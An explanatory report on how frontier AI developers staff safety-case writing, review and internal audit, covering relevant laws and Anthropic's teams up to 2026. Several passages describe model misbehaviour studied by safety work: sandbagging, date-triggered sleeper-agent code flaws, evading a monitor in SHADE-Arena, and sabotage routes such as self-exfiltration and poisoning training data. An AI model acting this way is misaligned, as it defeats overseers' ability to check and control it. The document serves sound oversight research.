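# Internal assurance and safety case teams at frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

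## What does an internal assurance team do?

An internal assurance team at a frontier AI developer writes, challenges or checks the arguments that an AI model is safe enough. Assurance is work that gives decision-makers justified confidence, or a justified lack of confidence, in a claim about safety. The term "assurance team" covers fewer people than "safety team" usually does, because it leaves out the researchers and engineers who build the model or its protections. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

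Many of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and sets out what it will do when a model has them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve. A framework applies to every frontier model a company makes, so somebody still has to show that a particular model, released in a particular way, is safe enough. Other industries have long made this kind of argument in a document called a safety case.

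### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other sectors followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when engineers came to doubt that following design rules made companies think hard about the safety of the whole system.

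Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) applied safety cases to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divide a safety case into objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The people writing the case start by assuming that the system is unsafe and have to argue that it is safe. The small example below uses these four parts.

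| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model online to anyone with a free account does not pose unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. |
| Sub-claim A | A model that stays below certain capability red lines could not cause such an event, even if it tried to. |
| Evidence for A | A report on the ways harm could come about; the results of a consultation in which experts set the red lines. |
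| Sub-claim B | This model stays below the red lines, and will do so for the next year. |
| Evidence for B | Evaluation results with the method and the test scripts; a report from outside testers who attacked the model; a forecast of later improvement. |

A critic would challenge the step from the evaluation results to sub-claim B. The testers know only that the model failed their tasks, but sub-claim B is that the model cannot do such things for anybody, for a year. The testers may have prompted the model badly, users may later connect it to better tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Buhl and colleagues deal with later improvement by building in a margin, so that the company must write a new case once the model has gained more than the margin allows. The case must address poor prompting and sandbagging separately, or it will not explain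 how the evidence supports the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues found this fault in a published template, which bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence without explaining why that evidence is enough.

The example uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm. Companies are becoming less able to make this argument. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that recent models had crossed capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the levels at which a company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. For such a model, the safety case writers must argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that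 no well-established methods existed for supporting such arguments, so checking them takes more skill and judgement than checking a test score.

Safety cases also have critics in the industries that invented them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do, and that a bad one can create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Their main complaint about AI safety cases is that most writing on them starts when the model is finished, whereas aerospace engineers can defend an engine by pointing to choices they made throughout its design. Buhl and colleagues do advise companies to start the case while planning the training run and to keep updating it after release, so the two groups disagree less than the critique sometimes suggests.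 Timing still matters for staffing, because a team that arrives a few weeks before launch can describe the model but can no longer change how the company made it.

### Five jobs that look alike

People outside these companies tend to treat all safety work as one activity. At least five jobs go on under that name.

Safety researchers look for general methods, such as ways to train a model to behave as its developers intend or to read what happens inside it. Safeguard builders apply these methods to a product by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, writing filters that block harmful output, and securing the files that contain the model. Evaluators run tests and report the results. Writers of the safety argument use those results and what is known about the safeguards to explain why the risk is acceptable. They may call their document a safety case or a risk report, which is a longer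 argument about how much risk the company's models pose and why the company accepts it. Checkers look for flaws in the argument. Some review the finished document against a standard, while others, who did not write the argument, stress-test it by deliberately trying to break it.

Evaluation is easily mistaken for assurance, but a company can have a large evaluation team and nobody responsible for checking whether the tests measure the right thing. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often run its evaluations too, at least during training, and that they have strong incentives to release quickly and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Some developers have a separate team run more tests before release, using prompts the builders have not seen. This improves the evidence, but someone still has to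 write the safety argument and someone else has to challenge it.

Buhl and colleagues propose that a designated safety case team write the case, an internal review team evaluate and approve it, and the company's leadership decide whether to release the model. They also want developers to commit not to release any future generation of models until a safety case has passed internal review. That would give the reviewers something close to a veto, since leaders could not release a model whose safety case had failed review, though they could still decline to release one whose case had passed.

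Finding suitable reviewers is difficult. Members of an outside ethics board would be fairly independent, but they have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. An internal safety team has both but is much closer to the people it is judging. Buhl and colleagues offer no formula for balancing these considerations, but they suggest that new review bodies begin by giving advice and gain decision-making power later. They write that without capable reviewers, errors and confirmation bias can seriously damage a safety case. Their sources include the official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

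One remedy they mention is to have a third party write a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous, for decision-makers to read beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but it isn't an argument against giving somebody the job of arguing that a system is dangerous.

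### The Three Lines Model

Buhl and colleagues point to the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk inside a company, as a way to assign the work. The model is especially common in finance, and Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted it. The first line consists of the managers and staff who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists in fields such as compliance, security or risk management, who help the first line and also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether risk management works and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks. External auditors and regulators are outside all three lines.

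The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which maintains the Three Lines Model, updated it on 8 July 2026. In the IIA's *Statements of Position*, internal audit remains the independent third line, and a chief audit executive who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect that independence. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for the accounting firm CRI, adds that second-line staff need enough distance from the first line to notice patterns, and that auditors may give advice but may not make management's decisions.

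The five jobs do not fit neatly into the three lines. Their placement below is inferred from the definitions, and for three of the jobs it depends on who the staff report to.

| Job | Line |
|---|---|
| Safety research | First, where the results go into the company's own models. Research for general publication falls outside the scheme. |
| Building safeguards | First. |
| Running evaluations | First if the model's builders run the tests, second if a separate risk team does. |
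| Writing the safety argument | First if the writers answer to the people launching the model, second if they belong to a specialist risk function. |
| Checking the argument | Second if the checkers report to management, third if they report to the board. |

The last row causes the most confusion. An internal review team of the kind Buhl and colleagues describe, which approves safety cases for the leadership, is normally a second-line body, however sceptical its members are. Internal auditors would ask whether the review process catches mistakes, whether reviewers see the evidence they need, and whether anything happens when they object. They would rarely redo the team's work on each model. Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the chief audit executive, who tells the board how far to trust that report.

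### The argument for internal audit

Schuett, who also co-wrote the safety case paper, wrote that as far as public information showed, no frontier developer had an internal audit function. He thought they needed one mainly because boards may lack important information. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they would like to hear. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett used the episode as a cautionary example but admitted that nobody could tell whether an audit function would have changed it.

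His other reasons are more specific to AI. In their safety frameworks, companies promised to pause development or release if safeguards proved inadequate. A pause would cost a company a great deal, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate and to comply only on the surface. To find out whether that was happening, auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff, read documents and ask which evaluations the company had chosen not to run. Employees who feared retaliation could also bring complaints to the auditors, who would be outside the management chain but still inside the company, where confidential information is safer.

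Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. It takes up senior people's time and may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months, which he considers good for society and possibly for the company. Senior managers can also undermine the auditors' independence through informal influence, whatever the formal reporting lines, which is why he wants external auditors as well. Finally, the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

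He concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. The empirical support comes from other industries, where studies link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a company with a good audit function is probably careful in other ways too. There was nothing to study yet at AI developers, so the argument relies on analogy and a plausible account of incentives.

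The public record had changed only a little by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Seven scored 0% on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. They caution that a company may do more or less than its documents describe.

### What an audit would look at

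Gomez and colleagues address the practical questions in a December 2025 paper, written partly to help companies meet a commitment in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle systemic risk. The paper distinguishes audits of the model, which check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour, from audits of the systems around it, which check whether access controls, logging and incident response work, and audits of governance, which check who can approve or stop a release.

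Model audits show the danger most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest as users find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but those findings may not reflect what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach and still left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues therefore see most value in combining the levels of audit.

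Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to figures Gomez and colleagues cite. An annual audit could therefore describe a process that has since handled three releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance, with faster reviews after incidents and automated monitoring for systems where logs can supply the evidence. Auditors who see only policies can judge only what a company intends. To find out whether staff follow the policies, they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs. Some of those logs would be dangerous if they leaked, so Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed and controls what they see.

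Gomez and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, assurance at frontier developers "remains largely confined to narrow technical domains". Companies commissioned outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test particular capabilities and behaviours, and they obtained security certificates. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence of anyone giving assurance about a company's governance as a whole, or about whether it kept to its own safety framework. They worked from professional standards and published literature, so they would have missed any audit function that a company kept private.

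The same problem affects any attempt to describe these teams from outside, which requires establishing how many people do the work, which of the five jobs they do, and what power they have. Headcount alone can mislead. Gomez and colleagues cite the British bank Monzo, which began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024, so a count of its internal audit employees in the early years would have been close to zero. Job titles can also mislead, since "safety" and "assurance" can describe a test engineer, a lawyer or a reviewer. Power is the hardest to establish, because it depends on whom the checkers report to, whether they can delay a release, and what the company did when they objected.

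## What have laws and pledges asked developers to staff?

In May 2024, governments began asking frontier developers to put people in charge of safety, and the requests have since grown more specific. In Seoul that month, companies promised only "sufficient resources". Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, outside auditors will examine how a company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for its safety rules. None of the Seoul, EU, California or Illinois texts sets a minimum number of staff.

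Companies may hire when a duty takes legal effect, or earlier, once they have good reason to expect it. A late draft or a bill with strong support can be reason enough. The date of legal effect is usually in the text, but the date when companies could first expect the duty is a matter of judgement.

### The Seoul pledge

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK government says more organisations had joined by then.

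The promise about staff is in the sixth commitment, which covers "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out the rest of the pledge. The text doesn't specify which roles, how much is sufficient, or whether the people who check a safety claim should be independent of those who make it. A company could keep the promise with one policy lead or a full risk department.

The companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess risks and to judge whether their safeguards work. They would explain in writing how they had chosen their risk thresholds. If a model's risk exceeded those thresholds, they would develop or release it only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards stayed below them. Somebody has to make that judgement, but the pledge doesn't require a written argument for each model.

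The companies also committed to be open about how they carry out the pledge, including its roles and resources. On its face, this is a promise to tell the public something about staffing. They kept an exception for sensitive commercial information whose disclosure would do more harm than good, and a company could easily read that exception as covering headcount.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the law's term for dangers specific to the most capable models. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission released a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. The experts who led the drafting of the code's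 safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the extra duties.

Companies had advance notice of the code. The experts began work in autumn 2024, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, was the basis for the final round of drafting. The underlying legal duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

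The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further into company organisation than any other text in the sequence. Companies that sign must define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. The chapter also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the arrangement described |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
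| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as a head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar person, supported by internal audit or an equivalent, who reports to the board or another independent body |

This is close to the Three Lines Model, with a board committee above it. A signatory may distribute the responsibilities differently, and the chapter lists internal assurance providers among the possible holders only "if available". Internal assurance is still required, so a company without an audit department must assign someone to tell the board, or an equivalent body, whether the company is handling risk adequately.

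Signatories must also give these people resources appropriate to the risk, including staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter is specific only about evaluators. Suitable qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Evaluators should have adequate staffing and enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. It has no comparable list for the people who write or check the safety argument.

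The company puts that argument in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply the justification without delay.

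After release, a company must revise the report when something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Once a year it must also assess whether its framework is still adequate, check whether it has followed the framework, and record any lapses. This recurring work is easier to sustain with permanent staff, though a company could hire consultants for a single report.

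The Model Report must describe the resources given to internal evaluation teams, so the AI Office should learn something about staffing. Outsiders will see little of this, because the public version is a summary and may leave it out. The AI Office also needs people who can read the reports critically, and the experts who chaired the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

### California's SB 53

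California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a year before the EU code appeared, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Senator Scott Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. That July he added a requirement for published safety protocols (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*), a month after a state report on frontier AI had recommended more transparency. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

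*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how they go about "instituting internal governance practices" to carry out the framework. The law doesn't name an officer, require an audit department, or prevent the people who built a model from reviewing their own safeguards.

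The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework requires a particular committee or officer to approve releases, bypassing them could therefore become a legal violation. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague description of governance is harder to breach.

SB 53 also creates a legal category of safety staff, though it does not require a company to employ any particular number of them. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The company may not retaliate against covered employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. A large developer must offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates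 to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors each quarter. Safety staff can therefore reach the board without going through their managers.

The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. For a company that already had a framework and published system cards, the extra work was mostly writing summaries, reporting incidents and keeping public statements accurate. The law expressly allows a company to put the required disclosures in a system card.

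### A safety case by another name

The phrase "safety case" does not appear in SB 53 or the EU safety chapter, the rules from this sequence that had taken effect by October 2026. It is also absent from the Seoul commitments and the operative sections of the Illinois act.

The EU Model Report comes closest to a safety case, with a counterpart to each of the four parts that Buhl and colleagues distinguish. The company must set criteria for acceptable risk, justify its conclusion that the model meets them, supply the evaluation results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, so it bears the burden of argument, as it would in a safety case.

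A well-made safety case would probably meet these requirements, but so could something weaker. The chapter requires a "detailed justification" but not a structure that ties each claim to its evidence. A long narrative could skip the step from a test result to a conclusion about the real world, which is the fault Feakins and colleagues found in a published safety case template. The chapter also does not require an independent team to approve the report. Its glossary defines a "confirmed" report as one that has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require.

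California requires less justification from developers than Europe does. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework, but it does not have to argue that a particular model is safe enough to release. A compliance officer could therefore prepare the Californian summaries from other people's results, but someone with technical judgement has to write, or at least supply, the European justification.

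### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. Under the New York bill, a large developer would have to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed separately on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, gives both signing dates and an effective date of 1 January 2027.

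The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the main transparency duties survived and that the threshold for a large developer now matches California's $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on disclosure by large developers and on rulemaking, so officials may add detail later.

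Illinois moved much faster. LegiScan's tracking page, *IL SB0315*, shows that SB 315 had made no progress for about a year when senators began amending it on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, and Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Developers may have had some earlier warning, because Representative Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the House, introduced a separate bill in the same session that also provided for outside audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

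The act takes effect in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the statement to name three contacts, the first of whom answers official inquiries. The state will not publish their details. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California, so someone must be available to decide quickly whether to report.

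Under the Illinois law, the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the audit requirement goes significantly beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the findings. The audit report must assess internal controls, including the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

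This clause comes closest to a check on whether safety staff have power. It does not directly require a company to appoint anyone, but a company with nobody in charge, or with somebody who cannot act, would have to explain that to an auditor. The audit is narrower in purpose than a safety case review. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the company's own framework, and does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough.

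### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would require a licensed outside body to assess whether a very large developer's framework and its governance policies and practices were adequate, according to the text dated 22 July. An auditor in Illinois can approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, but an assessor under the federal bill would have to consider whether the framework was weak. The company would then need staff who could defend its choices on technical grounds.

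Federal law could also displace the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the state act. Congress could still end the Illinois audits by overriding state law outright. A company planning for 2028 therefore has some reason to wait before building a large function around them.

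On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The EU chapter and the Illinois act contain similar arrangements, but a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty under it.

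### When each duty became likely

The third EU draft, the passage of the RAISE Act and the July amendment to SB 53 all came between March and July 2025, so a rise in hiring during those months could have been a response to any of them, or to none. A company might also have started hiring in 2024 in anticipation of SB 1047, which never took effect. The staff functions in the table are inferences from the duties, except where a text names a role.

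| Duty | When companies could expect it | When it binds | Staff function implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary; frameworks due by February 2025 | People assigned to assess risk and maintain a framework |
| EU safety chapter | March 2025, with the third draft | Code voluntary; legal duties from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Board committee, risk executive, internal audit or equivalent, qualified evaluators, writers of the justification |
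| California SB 53 | July 2025, with the amended bill | 1 January 2026 | Framework and report writers, governance staff, handlers of incidents and internal complaints |
| New York RAISE Act | June 2025; final form in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and report writers, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure and whistleblower duties | May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Three named contacts, handlers of internal complaints |
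| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit | May 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Senior staff with authority over controls, people to supply evidence to auditors |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | July 2026, as a proposal | Not law | Technical staff able to defend the framework's adequacy |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Board committee, internal control staff, contacts for an external auditor |

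## Who writes and tests safety arguments at Anthropic?

In 2024, before any of the legal duties described above had taken effect, Anthropic advertised for a Safety Cases Manager in London. The post was on a new Responsible Scaling team, named after the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. In the job listing, *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London*, the company said the team would help leaders agree on a practical approach to scaling, get other teams to carry out the policy, and use what it learned to improve later versions. The company hoped to borrow from nuclear security, biosecurity, systems safety, autonomous vehicles, aerospace and cybersecurity, and planned to hire people from a mix of disciplines.

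The job title included the phrase "safety case", but the listed duties did not. The manager would run safeguard projects from the first requirements to the final checks, agree plans with the security and trust and safety teams, and coordinate access controls, usage restrictions, monitoring and incident response. The closest thing to assurance was a sample project to design a standard process for safety reviews of new models before release. Anthropic wanted at least four years' experience leading complex technical projects but did not ask for experience in any of the industries it hoped to learn from. The salary was £265,000 to £400,000 plus equity, which suggests a senior post.

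Most of this is building safeguards, which is first-line work. An outsider going by job titles would have counted a project manager role at Anthropic as a safety case specialist role.

It is unclear whether Anthropic filled the manager's job it advertised, and the Responsible Scaling team is hard to trace after 2024. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "internal subject matter experts" draft the company's risk reports, but the policy does not name a team. Alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as their developers intend, also worked on safety cases. In *Lessons from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's work, Bowman (2025) said that he and his colleagues had worked on such cases for more than two years, which means they started before the company advertised the manager's job.

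### Alignment Stress-Testing

By the time of the advert, Anthropic probably already had a team to attack its safety work. Evan Hubinger announced the Alignment Stress-Testing team in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (12 January 2024), with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid as its first members. The company had given them a mandate to look for ways its alignment methods and evaluations could fail, and to demonstrate those failures in experiments.

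The team gained a formal role when Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024. As Hubinger (2024) explained that month in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, staff wrote a capabilities report after running new evaluations and a safeguards report when the results called for new protections. The policy required the company to seek feedback on both reports from internal teams before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision. Hubinger's team was responsible for this review. He called it a "second line of defense" behind the people who ran the evaluations and built the protections, which is close to how the Three Lines Model defines the second line. His team advised the managers who made the decision, so it was not an internal audit function.

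Hubinger's team also does research, much of it on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species, such as mice, that are studied to understand a disease. For its "sleeper agents" work, the team built models that put security flaws into computer code when the prompt gave the date as the following year. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

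Hubinger sees two uses for these models. Researchers can test a company's argument that a model is safe by checking whether the same argument would also apply to a model they know is dangerous. If nobody can make a convincing safety case for advanced systems, the misbehaving models become evidence for pausing or taking other drastic action. The research therefore directly supports the review work, although the two compete for the same people's time.

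Hubinger also invited readers of an online forum to tell him what Anthropic should do differently, because spotting the company's possible safety mistakes was one of the team's core responsibilities. He promised to read every reply but expected to answer few, to avoid revealing private information. The team had three named members at its launch, and its present size is unclear.

### The officer, the testers and the safeguard builders

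The Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. The officer and the chief executive jointly approve risk reports, so they decide whether an argument is good enough after others have written and criticised it.

Evaluators produce much of the evidence for safety arguments. In 2025 the Frontier Red Team, led by Logan Graham, tested Claude models for dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

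The Safeguards team builds protections. Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stronger set aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The team's new head, who had joined from Google DeepMind a few weeks earlier, then advertised for machine-learning specialists in a forum post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. The team was building filters to check every exchange with Opus models for dangerous content, and the new head said the work was hard because legitimate security research can look like an attack. The openings included roles for individual researchers and managers, and applicants did not need safety experience.

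Mrinank Sharma, who led a separate team called Safeguards Research, resigned in February 2026. Scripps News reported that he wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it had been difficult to make sure the organisation's principles really guided its actions. The passages Scripps quoted or described did not identify a particular decision. Judging by his title, Sharma was a researcher and not a reviewer of safety arguments, so his departure is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's internal review was working. His letter does show that at least one senior member of the safety staff doubted whether the company was acting on its values.

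### The pilot sabotage risk report

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), its first full argument about the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes. Company policy already required an "affirmative case" for models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed it, so no decision depended on the report, and the company treated the work as practice. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the main report, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it internally.

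The writers avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, without claiming to have met a preset level. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, the document had arguments, evidence and scope but no fixed objective. Bowman also said that in other industries the term implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI developers do not yet have.

By sabotage the writers meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) defended three general claims about Opus 4:

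| Claim | Main evidence | Weakness the writers acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. | It made clear errors in tests and in everyday use, even on small software projects. | The model might underperform on purpose, which they thought very unlikely. |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. | Three tests of sabotage skills produced behaviour that an automated monitor could usually catch. | Better prompting might have drawn out noticeably stronger performance. |
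| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one conversation to the next. | An audit of its behaviour and monitoring of its use inside the company found no such goals. | It might still take clearly harmful actions in rare, isolated situations. |

One of the three tests, SHADE-Arena, gave a model an innocent main task and a harmful side task and measured whether it could complete the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning at length, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Another test checked whether the model could deliberately do bad research without being detected. The model's sabotage was generally either obvious often enough to catch or so slight that the work was still adequate.

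The writers did not think these claims were enough by themselves, so they examined nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company or distorting government decisions. For each, they judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour. They were least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to damage Anthropic, although this was also the route furthest from direct catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an independent analysis, also found the evidence fairly weak against poisoned training data and against a model running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company.

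Overall, they judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They gave no probability because they could not agree on a precise one.

According to Bowman, the team originally planned to argue separately that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it did not want to, and that the company would stop it if it tried, with each argument supporting the conclusion on its own. The first was already doubtful for simple kinds of sabotage, the second could not exclude rare lapses, and no frontier developer had all the monitoring needed for the third. The writers instead made a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently for each route to harm.

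Preparing the report took about six months, mostly spent gathering information. The writers asked who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman said this meant talking to hundreds of people. Most of the staff who supplied evidence are therefore not among the four named writers, though some of those consulted spent perhaps an hour on the report. As an example of the questions' practical benefits, Bowman cited an untracked problem with file permissions that turned out to matter for two or three of the routes to harm.

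### What the internal reviewers disputed

The Stress-Testing team could see everything Anthropic had removed from the public version. It checked the facts, analysed many of the results independently and wrote its own critique. Anthropic also asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. The writers finished the main draft on 20 August and kept revising it with the reviewers until late October.

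Hubinger and Ziegler accepted the conclusion but, according to Bowman, disagreed with some of the writers' framing. Bowman and colleagues said that the internal reviewers and the nonprofit METR, which did a separate review, questioned some of the reasoning and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. The writers largely agreed with the reviewers and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus because they considered the subject urgent.

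The process led the writers to substantially revise their list of threats, and led Anthropic to change its training so that models' written reasoning would better reflect what they were doing. But staff had misunderstood one another about whether past training had discouraged models from revealing harmful information in that reasoning, and this came to light only when METR asked. The misunderstanding counts against relying on internal review alone, since people inside a company can share a mistaken belief about how it works.

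Internal reviewers also have a financial interest in the company, because Anthropic's pay packages include equity. The 2026 policy bars outside reviewers of risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic, so employees with equity could not meet that standard. The research record of Hubinger's team suggests that this interest has not made it timid, but the interest limits how much an outsider can conclude from the team's agreement.

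### Regular risk reports from 2026

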